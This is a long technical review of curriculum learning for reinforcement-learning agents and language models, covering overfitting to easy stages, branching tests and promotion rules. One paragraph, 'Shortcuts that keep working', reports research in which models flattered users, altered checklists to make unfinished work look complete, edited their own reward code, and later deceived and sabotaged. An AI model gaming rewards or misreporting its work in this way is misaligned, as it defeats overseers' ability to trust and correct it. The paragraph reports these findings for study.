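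In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) worked out conditions under which training from easy to hard problems helps. They studied a simpler form of training in which, each round, the model answers a set of questions, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model learns to imitate the right ones. This reinforces successes, as GRPO does, but doesn't push the model away from failures.

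A better model produces more correct answers and so gives itself more data for the next round. Leaving out some small corrections, the theory guarantees that a model with accuracy x will, with high probability, have an accuracy of at least

1 − κ/√x

after one more round. The number κ depends on the model and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions per round.

Suppose κ is 0.2. If the model starts above about 4% accuracy, the guaranteed level rises from round to round and approaches 77%, but if it starts lower, the guaranteed level falls. With four times as many questions, κ is 0.1, so the model only has to start above 1%, and the guaranteed level approaches 89%.

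An easy first level helps because the first round depends on the model's accuracy on that level, which is more likely to be above the threshold. Each later round starts from a lower accuracy because its questions are harder. If the step up in difficulty is too large, accuracy falls below the threshold and the guarantee fails. The order of the levels makes little difference if they are nearly equal in difficulty. The theory therefore favours moderate steps, enough questions and a model with some initial skill.

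Liu and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to find the length of the shortest path through a network. The easy-to-hard order had its largest advantage over a fixed mixture when accuracy on the first level was roughly 15% to 41% higher, in relative terms, than on the second. In another test, the order generally began to help only at about 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

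They also trained Qwen3-8B, a larger model, for three rounds on arithmetic, algebra and number problems that came in easy, medium and hard versions. A parameter ρ controlled how strictly the rounds followed the easy-to-hard order. At ρ = 0, every round used an equal mixture of the three levels, and at ρ = 1, each round used only one level. At ρ = 0.8, about 87% of the questions in a round came from its own level and the rest from the other two.

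Partial staging gave the best result in nine of the ten reported kinds of problem. Full staging did worse than the fixed mixture in four of the ten. For one kind of arithmetic problem, accuracy was 17.1 points above the fixed mixture's at ρ = 0.8 and 10.6 points above it at ρ = 1. For finding the nearest whole-number root, slight staging raised accuracy by 2.5 points, but full staging lowered it by 6.6.

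Several of the smaller differences are within the margin of error, and the researchers left out kinds of problem where the order had little measurable effect. The results still help reconcile the earlier studies. Training in strict stages can be worse than training on a plain mixture, while a schedule that favours the current level but keeps some problems from the others can be better than both. The best Gaussian setting on Blocksworld was the one that mixed the levels most, which fits this pattern.

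The theory compares guaranteed minimums, so it can't prove that one order does better than another. It also has no explicit term for a shortcut learned early. In this account, a curriculum fails when a model has too few correct answers to learn from, whatever strategy it used before.

### Later problems can damage earlier skills

Training on later levels can also reduce a model's accuracy on earlier ones. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*, trained three models on three sets of mathematics problems in order of difficulty. They measured accuracy on each level just after the model had trained on it and again at the end of the curriculum. Average accuracy fell by 0.5% to 2.4% in relative terms. They averaged the results over four runs and don't say whether they used reinforcement learning.

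Some of the errors look like shortcuts. One model solved a simple problem correctly after the first level. After the last level, it skipped the working and gave the wrong answer, 2, which was more common in the later training problems. Another model worked through a word problem correctly but then reported the amount of money left over instead of the required quantity. Questions about leftover money were common in its training data. Unlike early shortcuts, these habits came from later training and hurt performance on easy problems.

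Yang and colleagues then added a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for earlier levels. Overall accuracy rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and problem set. For the smaller Qwen model on MATH, it rose from 71.9% to 74.6%, and accuracy on the harder levels became steadier, with a slight upward trend. This suggests that easy problems had not mainly taught bad habits, because the penalty would have preserved those habits and should have made the hard levels worse.

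This is evidence against crowding out in mathematics, at least for models that can already solve many of the problems. All three models were skilled before the curriculum began, and the researchers used very low learning rates, so training on the easy levels was unlikely to create a strong new habit.

### Training with temporary advice

A developer can also make a task easier by leaving the problem unchanged but giving the model advice, then removing the advice in the final stage. Following the advice step by step could be an early shortcut in such a curriculum, because it works well until the advice is removed.

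In *PATS*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) designed a training method with this risk in mind. Their agents do household tasks in a text-based simulation, shop on a simulated website and answer questions by searching for information. During training, each agent receives short written rules drawn from its own successes and failures, but it must work without them once training ends.

A second language model edits the rules after each batch of attempts. If the agent rarely succeeds at a type of task, the editor adds more specific advice. If the agent succeeds some of the time, the editor revises the advice to address the remaining mistakes. Once the agent succeeds reliably, the editor removes advice the agent no longer needs. The aim is a success rate near 50%, where nearly every GRPO group contains both successes and failures.

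Shi and colleagues warn that too little advice leaves the agent failing the same way each time, while too much may keep it from learning anything that generalises. They say earlier methods that only add advice work well but leave the agent dependent on it, and methods that only remove advice are less competitive. Their own agents came within about 3% of the best competing methods and used 25% to 50% fewer tokens. The comparison is between whole training methods, so it doesn't isolate how much harm a longer period of strong advice would do.

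### Shortcuts that keep working

Some ways of gaming a reward work in hard tasks as well as easy ones, so later training may reinforce them instead of correcting them. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward. It changed that code in its own favour in 45 of 32,768 attempts, although it had never trained on that task. A model that had not been through the series never did so in 100,000 attempts. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that models that learned to cheat on realistic programming tasks became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in other tests.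 Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in the programming tasks largely prevented this effect, even though they still cheated.

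## How to detect overfitting to early stages

Most of the language-model experiments compared different orders of training problems. To tell whether an agent has spent too long on easy stages, a developer has to vary the length of those stages and keep the later training the same. The metrics developers usually watch during training can't replace that comparison.

The win rate is the most visible of these figures, but it drops at promotion whether or not a team has bad habits. In self-play, it can also look healthy while a habit persists, because a team wins as often as it loses against an exact copy of itself, whether both teams rush or both pass.

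Promotion thresholds create another false sign of overfitting. They keep slow learners in the early stages longest, so agents with long early practice may do badly later simply because they learn slowly. The developer therefore has to fix each agent's amount of early practice in advance.

### The branching test

The most direct test is to train an agent in the early stages, save copies of it (checkpoints) at several fixed points, and then train each copy in the target stage for the same number of steps. The developer repeats this with several random seeds and also trains agents from scratch in the target stage.

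Let S(m, B) be the average target-stage score of agents that practise for m steps in the early stages and then train for B steps in the target stage. The overfitting gap is

G(m, B) = max S(m′, B) − S(m, B),

where the maximum covers every tested amount m′ up to and including m. The gap is zero if no shorter early stage gives a better result, and positive if one does.

The table shows invented win rates against a fixed set of opponents, with two possible outcomes for the longest early stage.

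| Steps in early stages | At promotion | After 10 million target-stage steps | After 50 million | After 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 million | 4% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| 20 million | 10% | 25% | 36% | 40% |
| 80 million, case A | 12% | 14% | 25% | 39% |
| 80 million, case B | 12% | 14% | 20% | 21% |

In case A, the gap at 80 million early steps is 11 points after both 10 and 50 million target-stage steps but only 1 point after 200 million, so the long early stage caused a delay. In case B, the gap grows from 11 to 16 and then 19 points, and the agent has almost stopped improving. The gap lasts through the tested budget, although no finite run can prove that the agent would never catch up.

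A developer who looked only at scores at promotion would miss the problem, because the agents that practiced longest score highest at that point. They would also miss it if they compared those agents only with agents that start from scratch, because even in case B the curriculum raises the final win rate from 12% to 21%. A shorter curriculum would raise it to 40%.

Training may have to run much longer than usual to show whether a performance gap is lasting or only a delay in learning. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* reports a robot-lifting experiment that ran for 3,000 iterations, twice the simulator's default. Without the curriculum, the runs that had failed still performed poorly, and even the successful ones leveled off below the runs with it, so the curriculum had improved final performance as well as learning speed.

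### Measures of transfer

Narvekar and colleagues describe the jumpstart (the initial gain), the time to threshold, the final score and the total reward ratio. The ratio compares the total reward that agents with and without earlier training collect up to a fixed point.

All four measures can also compare agents with long and short early practice. In case A, the agent with 80 million early steps starts 2 points ahead of the agent with 20 million and finishes 1 point behind. Time to threshold and total reward show a delay that is hard to see in the final scores. The first agent needs 50 million target-stage steps to reach a 25% win rate, while the second needs 10 million. The first agent also wins only about 80% as many matches over the whole target stage, assuming win rates change linearly between measurements.

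These figures measure weak transfer, which leaves out the early steps. Under strong transfer, which includes them, the times to reach 25% become 130 million and 30 million steps. Weak transfer is the right measure for finding out whether early practice damaged the agent, but strong transfer matters more to a game studio deciding how to use a week of computing. Researchers usually leave out the effort of designing the curriculum because it is hard to measure.

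### Branching tests in 2025 and 2026

Several recent experiments have this design, although their early stages teach by example instead of rewarding success on easy tasks. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to use a programming tool for mathematics. The model first imitated another model's solutions. The researchers then started reinforcement learning from copies saved after 1, 8 and 16 passes through those solutions.

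The copies from passes 1 and 16 eventually collapsed. Before reinforcement learning, the copy from pass 16 had scored higher on single attempts than the copy from pass 8, so this score did not predict its collapse. The researchers suspect that it had begun to imitate quirks of the other model. The probabilities that its generation software and training software assigned to the same text also differed by about five times as much. Too much early training evidently did harm here, but not through an early shortcut.

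Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, trained simulated robot arms on human demonstrations and compared the final checkpoint with an earlier one that succeeded about as often. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, agents that started from the earlier checkpoint did better. With a different algorithm that could change the whole policy, those agents did better on four of five tasks.

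The researchers also tried a much earlier checkpoint with a lower success rate. It could lag at first, but on some tasks it eventually overtook the others. A developer who tested only with a small budget would have ranked the checkpoints in the wrong order.

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), language-model agents received different kinds of early training, then identical reinforcement learning. The performance gap between them grew in a simulation of household tasks and narrowed in other tests, but never reversed. A single measurement at the end would not have shown whether the gap was growing or narrowing.

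In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied the content of early training instead of its length. They taught a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using data in which some digits were much more common than others, and then continued with reinforcement learning. The more uneven the early data, the more steps the network needed to master the rare digits. A developer would look for a similar pattern in a curriculum, with delays that grow as early training becomes more biased.

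### Testing every checkpoint on every stage

A branching test needs many training runs, but a developer can score existing checkpoints without training them any further. The scores go into a table with one row per checkpoint and one column per stage. For the two-action football example, it would look like this:

| Checkpoint | Stage one | Target stage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70% | 23% |
| Stage one, at 80% | 80% | 14% |
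| Stage one, at 89% | 89% | 6% |
| Late in target stage, passing 97.5% of the time | 51% | 39% |

During early practice, the stage-one score rises while the target-stage score falls, which indicates an early shortcut. In full football, every early checkpoint might score zero in the target stage, so scores from the stages in between would be more informative. A lower stage-one score doesn't always mean forgetting. In the last row, it drops because the agent has switched to a strategy that suits the target stage.

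Such a table can reveal a shortcut but not crowding out, because it doesn't measure how well each checkpoint would learn with more training.

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tables to compare five training orders for language models, with the same number of updates for each. After training on arithmetic problems of one to five steps, a small Llama model solved 98% of one-step problems with either random or easy-to-hard order. On ten-step problems, it solved 60% with random order and 63% with easy-to-hard order. No order had a consistent advantage across models and tasks. This is evidence against lasting overfitting to easy problems in this setting, but the comparison covers only the end of training, and the researchers note that a curriculum might still affect speed.

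The test conditions must stay the same for every checkpoint. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid robot in four stages and saved the network between stages but not the curriculum level. At one boundary, the average terrain level fell from 5.6 to 3.5 and the top speed in training from 1.7 to 1.0 metres per second. Training scores from before and after that boundary therefore came from different tasks.

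Exploration can also distort a test. During training, a measure of how high Bora's robot lifted its foot reached 61–69% of the target. Without the random variation in its movements, the robot didn't lift the foot at all. A football developer should test the agent both with and without random action choices.

Running more trials doesn't correct a biased test. When Bora started all the robots at the same moment, 88% fell after a gentle push from one side and only 50% fell after a push four times as strong, because the push always came at the same point in their stride.

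### Outside opponents and styles of play

At least some test opponents should stay fixed and come from outside the agent's self-play. In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games*, the revised version of their football paper, Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2026) used a scripted team that their agents had met only in the first scenario. To expose a rush, the test must include an opponent that is good at stopping it. The developer should look at the worst result as well as the average, since a team can beat most opponents and still lose nearly every match to one of them.

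Scores don't show how a team plays, so to look for a rush, the developer can measure the share of goals that follow a solo run, the number of passes before each goal and the share of goals with an assist. It's best to choose these measures before seeing the results and to calculate them per attack, because a team with less of the ball will pass less. A large share of solo goals is a bad sign only if solo runs work poorly in the target stage.

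### Whether the alternative is still within reach

A policy network gives a probability for each action. The developer can collect positions in which a pass is the better choice and record the probability each checkpoint gives to passing. The probabilities multiply over a longer move, so an agent with a 10% chance of making each of three passes tries the whole move only once in 1,000 opportunities.

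When the developer can't list the good alternatives, repeated attempts give a rougher measure. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeds. If the policy succeeds with probability q from a given start, then

pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − q)^k over all starts.

A policy that always succeeds from half the starts and never from the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50%. A policy that succeeds half the time from every start also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%. The second policy is much easier to improve because it sometimes succeeds from every start, which gives it successes to learn from in each case.

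In the robot-arm experiments, pass@k for large k often fell near the end of the early stage while pass@1 held steady or kept rising. The robots became more reliable from easy starts but lost the ability to succeed from some hard ones. Among checkpoints with similar pass@1, those with higher pass@k at large k did better after reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues warn that pass@k at large k can't rank checkpoints whose pass@1 differs widely.

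*Thomson* (2026) describes a similar check on a language model between two stages of training. The developers worried that the first stage, which taught the model to prefer better answers, might have narrowed its range of answers. They gave it several attempts at each of a set of problems from the next stage, reinforcement learning. The best reward among its attempts had risen for every number of attempts they tried.

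An agent may avoid an alternative strategy because it can't carry that strategy out. To test this, the developer can start the agent partway through the alternative, for example with the ball at the feet of an unmarked teammate who has just received a pass. If the agent usually scores from there, it can finish the move but rarely starts it. If it usually loses the ball, passing more often won't help until the rest of the move improves.

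The developer can also check whether the agent misjudges the alternative. Sun and colleagues simulated 16 continuations of each of eight possible actions in the same situation, then compared the success rates with a critic's predictions. In football, the developer could force a pass and a run from the same position and let the policy continue from there. If the passes lead to more goals but the critic rates the runs higher, the agent undervalues passing, which it can already do. If the runs lead to more goals, the agent needs practice at passing.

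### Finding the cause

Once a branching test shows a gap, the developer can copy the stalled agent several times to find out whether it lacks experience or learns poorly from the experience it has. One copy continues as before, for comparison.

The developer gives another copy forced practice by starting some of its attacks just after a pass, and later returns to ordinary starts to see whether any gain lasts. If the copy improves more than the comparison agent, missing experience was probably part of the problem. If it doesn't, it may still have had too little practice, like the agents that only occasionally visited the better route in the theory of overlapping features by Shi and colleagues, so the developer should try more than one amount of practice.

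A third copy tests for impaired learning. The experiments on primacy bias tested for it by training a new network on a failing agent's stored data. With PPO, the developer would have to record that data specially.

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, found a way to add fresh weights without changing the agent's behaviour at first. They freeze the last layers of the network, h, and add two identical sets of new layers with random weights. Only one of the new sets trains. For an input x, the network's output is

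h(x) + h_new,trained(x) − h_new,frozen(x).

The two new sets of weights cancel out at first, so the agent plays exactly as before. The number of trainable weights also stays the same, so any later improvement probably comes from a better ability to learn.

The researchers tried this on 57 Atari games, with three seeds for each. In Phoenix, the agent's score had stopped rising, and the fresh weights doubled its final score. In Assault, the score had also stopped rising, but the fresh weights made no difference. At about 2,800 points, Assault starts to require an action the agent hadn't needed before, which is much like an early shortcut. The result suggests that the agent could still learn but lacked the right experience.

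The table gives the most likely explanation for each combination of results.

| Forced practice | Fresh weights | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | No effect | Too little experience of the alternative |
| No effect | Helps | Impaired learning |
| Helps | Helps | Both problems contribute |
| No effect | No effect | Both problems block progress, the practice was too short, or the stage is too hard |

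If neither treatment works alone, the developer can apply both to another copy. The two problems may well occur together, since Klein and colleagues list insufficient exploration among the effects of plasticity loss.

A quicker check is to compare the best attacks an agent has produced with its average ones. If its data already contain many good passing moves but it doesn't learn to repeat them, a lack of experience can't fully explain the failure. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) proposes an estimator for telling whether exploration or optimization is limiting an agent.

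### Costs and false results

Testing four amounts of early practice with ten seeds each requires 40 runs of the target stage. At about a week per run, as in the football experiments at Electronic Arts, that is 40 weeks of machine time, so a developer might start with a smaller game.

Using fewer seeds saves money but can hide a real gap. Suppose the final scores of otherwise identical runs have a standard deviation of 8 points. The difference between two averages of n runs each then has a standard error of

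8 × √(2/n).

This is 5.1 points with five runs and 2.5 with 20. Five runs per group would be enough to detect the 19-point gap in case B, but not a 5-point gap. The early training also has to be repeated with different seeds, because ten copies of one checkpoint share whatever was unusual about that early run.

The overfitting gap is biased upwards because the formula takes the highest of several noisy averages. Even if early practice makes no difference, the measured gap will usually be above zero. To avoid this, the developer can use half the seeds to choose the best shorter early stage and the other half to measure the gap.

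Reporting only the best run creates a similar problem. With the same standard deviation and normally distributed scores, the best of five runs is on average about 9 points above the mean, and the best of 20 is about 15 points above it. Two equally good methods would appear to differ by about 6 points if one had five runs and the other had 20.

The choice of checkpoint within a run matters too. *BuggyMLE* reports overfitting late in training on all three of its curricula. For each curriculum, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest validation score on its target difficulty. They warn against comparing these scores between curricula, because the problems and rewards differed. *Budget Internalization* (2026) gives results for both the checkpoint that scored best on validation problems and the final one. The main pattern appeared in all 18 runs with either checkpoint, so picking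 a favourable checkpoint can't explain it.

Models trained for the same amount of time don't always get the same amount of training. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents prepared language models that then all went through the same five-hour reinforcement stage. Some models that wrote long answers completed only about 90 updates, while models that wrote short ones completed 200 to 250. The number of games can also be a poor measure. In football, practice games that end at the first goal are shorter than full matches. A developer should therefore compare environment steps and network updates, not hours or games.

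The learning rate can also produce a false gap. Many developers lower it steadily over a run, so an agent with a longer early stage enters the target stage with a lower rate and learns more slowly. This would look just like plasticity loss. Restarting the schedule at the beginning of the target stage gives every copy the same learning rates.

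## When to promote an agent and what it should keep practising

If a branching test shows that a long early stage does harm, the stage can be shortened, but an agent that moves up too early rarely scores in its new stage. This brings back the sparse reward that the curriculum was meant to avoid. If the agent moves up too late, it has practised its shortcut for longer and tries other strategies less often.

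An agent that moves up too early may score so rarely that most batches of training data contain no goals. Suppose the algorithm updates the policy after each batch of 100 attacks. If the agent scores on one attack in 1,000 in the new stage, 90% of the batches contain no goal. That falls to 37% if it scores on one attack in 100, and to less than 1% if it scores on one in 20.

Promotion should depend on whether the agent scores often enough in the next stage to learn there, but most promotion rules are based only on its performance in the current stage. In the two-action example, an untrained agent already meets this condition in the target stage, so a developer who tested it there would skip stage one. Training the agent in stage one until it scores highly only makes it worse at the target stage.

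Full football is harder for an untrained agent, which almost never scores. The developer can still test each checkpoint on the next stage and promote the agent once it scores on, say, one attack in 20. Florensa and colleagues use a similar principle to choose starting points.

### Thresholds, plateaus and time limits

The simplest rule is to promote an agent when its win rate reaches a fixed threshold, but an agent can pass by luck. With an 80% threshold and 20 games per test, an agent whose true win rate is 70% has a 24% chance of passing one test and a 74% chance of passing at least one of five. With 200 games per test, its chance of passing any one test is about 0.1%. A minimum stage length also helps, because it prevents a lucky first test from ending the stage.

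A threshold can also rise from stage to stage, as in the Electronic Arts curriculum. The agent then moves quickly through the stages where crude strategies work best, and has to do better in the later ones, which are closer to a real match.

A plateau rule promotes the agent when its score stops rising. It needs no target score, so it suits stages where the developer doesn't know how well an agent could do. But it is probably the worst of these rules for early shortcuts, because by the time the score levels off, the shortcut has taken over. In the two-action example, when the agent scores on 89% of its attacks in stage one, its score is rising at about 1% of its initial speed and it passes on one attack in 40. A plateau rule can also promote an agent far too early, since the score is flat before learning starts.

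A maximum stage length limits how long the agent can practise a shortcut, regardless of the promotion rule. But it may also move slow learners up before they can score at all.

### Difficulty that follows the score

Stages don't have to be separate steps. Bassich, Foglino and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning with a Progression Function*, describe difficulty as a number between 0 and 1 that can change at any time. The simplest progression function raises it in a straight line until it reaches 1, at a moment the developer fixes in advance. Their adaptive version ties it to the agent's score. If *d* is the difficulty, *P* the score, *i* the length of a recent window and *k* a constant, then

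d_t = d_{t−1} + k × (P_t − P_{t−i}) / i,

with *d* kept between 0 and 1. Difficulty rises while the agent improves and falls when it gets worse. This rule moves a rapidly improving rusher on quickly, whereas a plateau rule holds it back until the improvement is over.

The researchers trained PPO agents in a football game with two attackers and two defenders on half a pitch. They did 50 runs for each rule. The table shows each rule's best average chance of scoring, with 95% confidence intervals.

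| How difficulty changes | Chance of scoring |
|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 62.0% ± 7.9 |
| Follows the score up and down | 65.7% ± 6.1 |
| Follows the score up, never down | 68.0% ± 5.0 |
| After a drop, varies randomly between the eased level and the hardest so far | 75.8% ± 1.4 |

The first three intervals overlap, so following the score isn't clearly better than a fixed schedule. The clear gain came from the last rule, which lets a struggling agent return to easier games without giving up the hard ones. Bassich and colleagues suggest that an agent needs this most after a sudden jump in difficulty. If the difficulty drops again immediately, the agent doesn't get enough time in the harder game to learn it.

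In one maze, the success rate was 79.3% with the fixed schedule and 97.8% with the best adaptive rule. The fixed schedule kept making the task harder whether or not the agent could solve it, and the agent's performance declined late in training.

### Spacing the stages by measured difficulty

A simulator's difficulty setting is just a number its designers chose. Moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 may barely change the game, or it may make defenders quick enough to stop a run. Bassich and colleagues argue that the gap in difficulty between two tasks should be proportional to the difference in how long an untrained agent takes to learn them.

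They also tested incorrect spacing by keeping the easiest and hardest games the same and distorting the scale between them. In the football game, small local distortions made almost no difference to the chance of scoring (75.2%), while broad ones lowered it to 67.0%. Scrambling the scale so that a higher number no longer meant a harder game lowered it to 21.6%. Agents in the mazes coped much better, perhaps because they trained in several copies of the task at once, each at its own difficulty.

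Some settings can't change gradually. In the same football game, the attackers either start with the ball or have to win it. The standard formula would have switched this setting halfway through the curriculum, but the researchers moved the switch to a difficulty of 0.2, when the agent still explores a lot. It makes sense to put such jumps early, before the agent has settled into a habit.

The best hand-made curriculum in *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* avoided the problem by raising the opponents' difficulty by only 0.001 whenever the agent's average return passed 0.9, which means winning by almost a goal per match. This let it reach a return of 1 against the hard team. Another curriculum raised the difficulty by 0.05 after every 100 training iterations, regardless of results, and reached −0.48. Training without a curriculum gave −1.4. The two curricula differ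 in both step size and promotion rule, so either could explain the gap. But together, small steps and a score requirement make the agent spend its time where the game gets harder, even if the developer doesn't know where that is.

With fewer stages, a developer can test several saved agents across the full range of settings and space the stages so that the agents' scores fall by similar amounts from one stage to the next. One agent isn't enough because a rusher's win rate collapses at the setting where defenders start to stop runs, while a passing team's might barely change.

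### More exploration after a promotion

A developer can also try to loosen the agent's habits when promoting it to the next stage. Küble, Hüller and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation* with an agent that moves through simulated rooms and tries to see as many objects as possible in 40 steps. The curriculum gives the agent 16 combinations of turn and step length in the first stage, then 48, 160 and finally 504 in later stages.

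Training runs for 1,000 blocks of 1,920 steps. Every 50 blocks, the program compares the latest 10 blocks with the 40 before them on three smoothed measures: the share of objects found, reward and episode length. The agent moves up if all three have improved by less than 2%. It stays in each stage for at least 50 blocks and has to leave after 250. If every promotion were forced, the agent would reach the last stage with a quarter of its training left.

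After each promotion, the weight on entropy in the training objective doubles, then returns to normal over 20 blocks. The larger weight gives the agent more reward for varying its actions, which should encourage it to try the movements it has just gained.

The study can't show whether this works, because no run used the curriculum without the boost. The curriculum as a whole did little to improve the final results. Agents that chose among all 504 movements as single options found fewer of the objects with the curriculum than without it (86% against 92%), and a smaller share of their moves avoided a collision (30% against 42%). Agents that chose the turn and the distance separately found 91% to 93% either way, and for them the curriculum mainly reduced collisions during training. Küble and colleagues had also tuned their settings, including the normal entropy weight, without the curriculum.

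The two-action example suggests that doubling the weight would help only modestly. If *p* is the chance of passing and *c* the entropy weight, the equation for recovery in the target stage becomes

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)² × [0.35 + c × ln((1 − p)/p)].

For an agent that passes on 2.5% of its attacks, raising *c* from 0.05 to 0.10 makes *p* grow about a third faster. The growth rate contains the factor *p*², so an agent that almost never passes still recovers slowly. Keeping *p* from falling so low in stage one would be safer. A novelty bonus such as random network distillation might do that if it started early enough, but at Electronic Arts it started too late.

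### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The idea of adding hard tasks to an easy stage is older than most of this research. Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a network to read a short computer program one character at a time and predict the number it would print. They controlled the difficulty through the number of digits and how deeply the operations were nested, and compared four ways of choosing examples:

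- only the target difficulty
- a strict order from easy to hard, moving on when progress stopped
- random difficulties throughout
- a combination, in which some examples followed the strict order and the rest had random difficulties

Training in strict order of difficulty sometimes did worse than using no curriculum. Combining that order with random difficulties beat the strict order on every task, and on the program task it also beat random difficulties alone and no curriculum. With the combination, the network could add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, measured per digit with the correct earlier digits supplied. On the simpler task of repeating a string of digits, random difficulties alone sometimes did as well as the combination or better.

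Zaremba and Sutskever thought the reason was how the network uses its memory. A network trained only on five-digit numbers spreads the five digits over its whole memory, because nothing in its training rewards saving space. It then has to reorganise that memory to handle six-digit numbers. Including a few longer numbers from the beginning would make it less likely to fill its memory with the short ones. This resembles crowding out, but in the use of memory instead of the choice of actions. They offered the memory explanation as plausible and did not examine the network's internals to check it.

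Their network also saw the correct answer to every example, so it learned something from a nine-digit sum even when its own answer was wrong. Most reinforcement learning agents lack this advantage, and an agent that never scores against a full team learns almost nothing from playing against it. Hard tasks are therefore worth adding early only if the agent sometimes succeeds at them, which usually means tasks from the next stage or two.

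The two-action example shows how much a given mixture can do. Suppose 20% of the attacks in stage one are against the full defence, and the policy can't tell the two defences apart. The average advantage of rushing falls from 0.40 to

0.8 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.25,

so the agent takes 1.6 times as long to develop the same habit. For passing to become the better choice, more than 53% of the attacks would have to be against the full defence. A small share of hard games delays the shortcut without removing it. If the policy can tell the defences apart, it can learn to pass against one and rush at the other, though shared weights may slow this down.

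Mixing easy tasks into training after promotion protects old skills. *An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning* puts unusual emphasis on this, and suggests that curricula may not come into wider use until they are robust to forgetting.

 

When that comparison appeared, in 2018, practical machine learning made little use of curricula.

For an agent with a shortcut, however, easy tasks can slow recovery. If 20% of attacks after promotion are still against the weak defence, the average advantage of passing falls from 0.35 to 0.20, and recovery takes 1.75 times as long. The developer should therefore keep the easy tasks that exercise skills the agent still needs, such as controlling the ball and shooting, and drop the ones that mainly reward the rush. In the language-model experiments on easy-to-hard schedules, some mixing also often beat strict stages, though the best amount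 varied by task.

### Letting an algorithm choose the tasks

Automatic curricula make these decisions instead of the developer. Some select the tasks with the most learning progress, meaning those on which the agent's score is changing fastest. Others select tasks with high estimated regret, which is the gap between the agent's performance and the best it could achieve.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a recent example of the second kind, called PATH. The developer supplies a graph of tasks whose arrows lead from easier tasks to slightly harder ones, for example from a maze to the same maze with a few more blocks. PATH then works as follows:

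1. It fills a list with easy starting tasks.
2. It picks tasks from the list at random and trains the agent on them with PPO.
3. If the agent's average return on a task reaches a threshold, PATH replaces the task with a randomly chosen harder one that follows it in the graph.
4. If the agent has tried a task a set number of times without reaching the threshold, PATH drops it and adds a new easy task.
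5. Once enough of these paths have ended, PATH starts to favour tasks with high estimated regret. When the agent solves one, PATH adds several of its successors, and it removes the tasks with the lowest estimates to make room.
6. From time to time it adds easy starting tasks again. If the agent still solves them, it moves on at once, and if it has forgotten them, it relearns them.

PATH can't calculate true regret, so it estimates it from the agent's critic. At each step it measures how far the rewards that followed exceeded the critic's prediction, counts any shortfall as zero, and averages the results. A high value means the agent has recently done better than the critic predicted, so it may have more to learn there.

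Liu and Chen compared PATH with three other methods, including PLR, the automatic curriculum from the physics puzzles, and ACCEL, which edits tasks it has just used. They gave each method five runs of 20,000 updates. On ten difficult hand-made mazes, PATH solved 98% on average, and PLR and ACCEL about 80%. Every method failed on most of the 1,000 random terrains for a two-legged walker like POET's, with PATH solving 11%, ACCEL 4%, PLR 2% and purely random training 1%.

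In the mazes, PATH never reached step 5, so its advantage there came from following random paths and moving on only after success. The walker runs reached it after about 8,000 updates. Walkers that stayed with random paths learned quickly and then levelled off, while those that used regret from the start learned slowly but kept improving. The combination did best. Its main drawbacks are that the developer has to supply the graph and that regret-based updates take nearly twice as long as random ones.

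### Whether automatic curricula notice a shortcut

In the two-action example, an agent that always rushes has regret only in the target stage, so a good curriculum would send it there. But if the critic correctly predicts that the agent will score with probability *q*, the agent beats the prediction by 1 − *q* whenever it scores, so PATH's estimate is *q*(1 − *q*). That is 0.09 in stage one and 0.0475 in the target stage, so the estimate wrongly favours stage one.

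PATH's threshold limits the damage, because an agent that scores 90% in stage one moves on anyway. It then fails to reach the threshold in the target stage, but PATH records only a low score, so its estimate can't distinguish a bad habit from a task that is too hard. The published scores and counts of solved terrains wouldn't reveal a habit like the kneeling gait either.

Learning progress can be even more misleading. When the agent in the example trains on a stage, its score there rises in proportion to the square of the difference between the two actions. This square is 0.16 in stage one and about 0.12 in the target stage, and the remaining factor, *p*²(1 − *p*)², is the same in both. A method that always picks the stage with more progress would therefore never leave stage one, even after the agent had almost stopped passing. Some methods also return to tasks on which the score has fallen,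 which would help here because practice in stage one lowers the target-stage score almost as fast as it raises the stage-one score.

Results from the football simulator are consistent with this worry. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* compared several methods of choosing among 11 scenarios over 10 million training steps. The agent trained with the method that followed learning progress scored 0.98 to 1 in the three scenarios that need only a run and a shot, but 0 in both passing scenarios. It lost to the hard team by an average of 4.98 goals, compared with 2.63 for an agent trained on random scenarios. The same method was the best of the simple methods in a set of small grid worlds. Each football result comes from a single run, so this is weak evidence at most.

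To detect a shortcut, a curriculum needs an outside estimate of what an agent could achieve, such as the score of a differently trained agent on the same task. The exploiters in AlphaStar's league came closer to providing this because they searched for ways to beat the main agent instead of measuring how well it was doing.

### Adding rewards in stages

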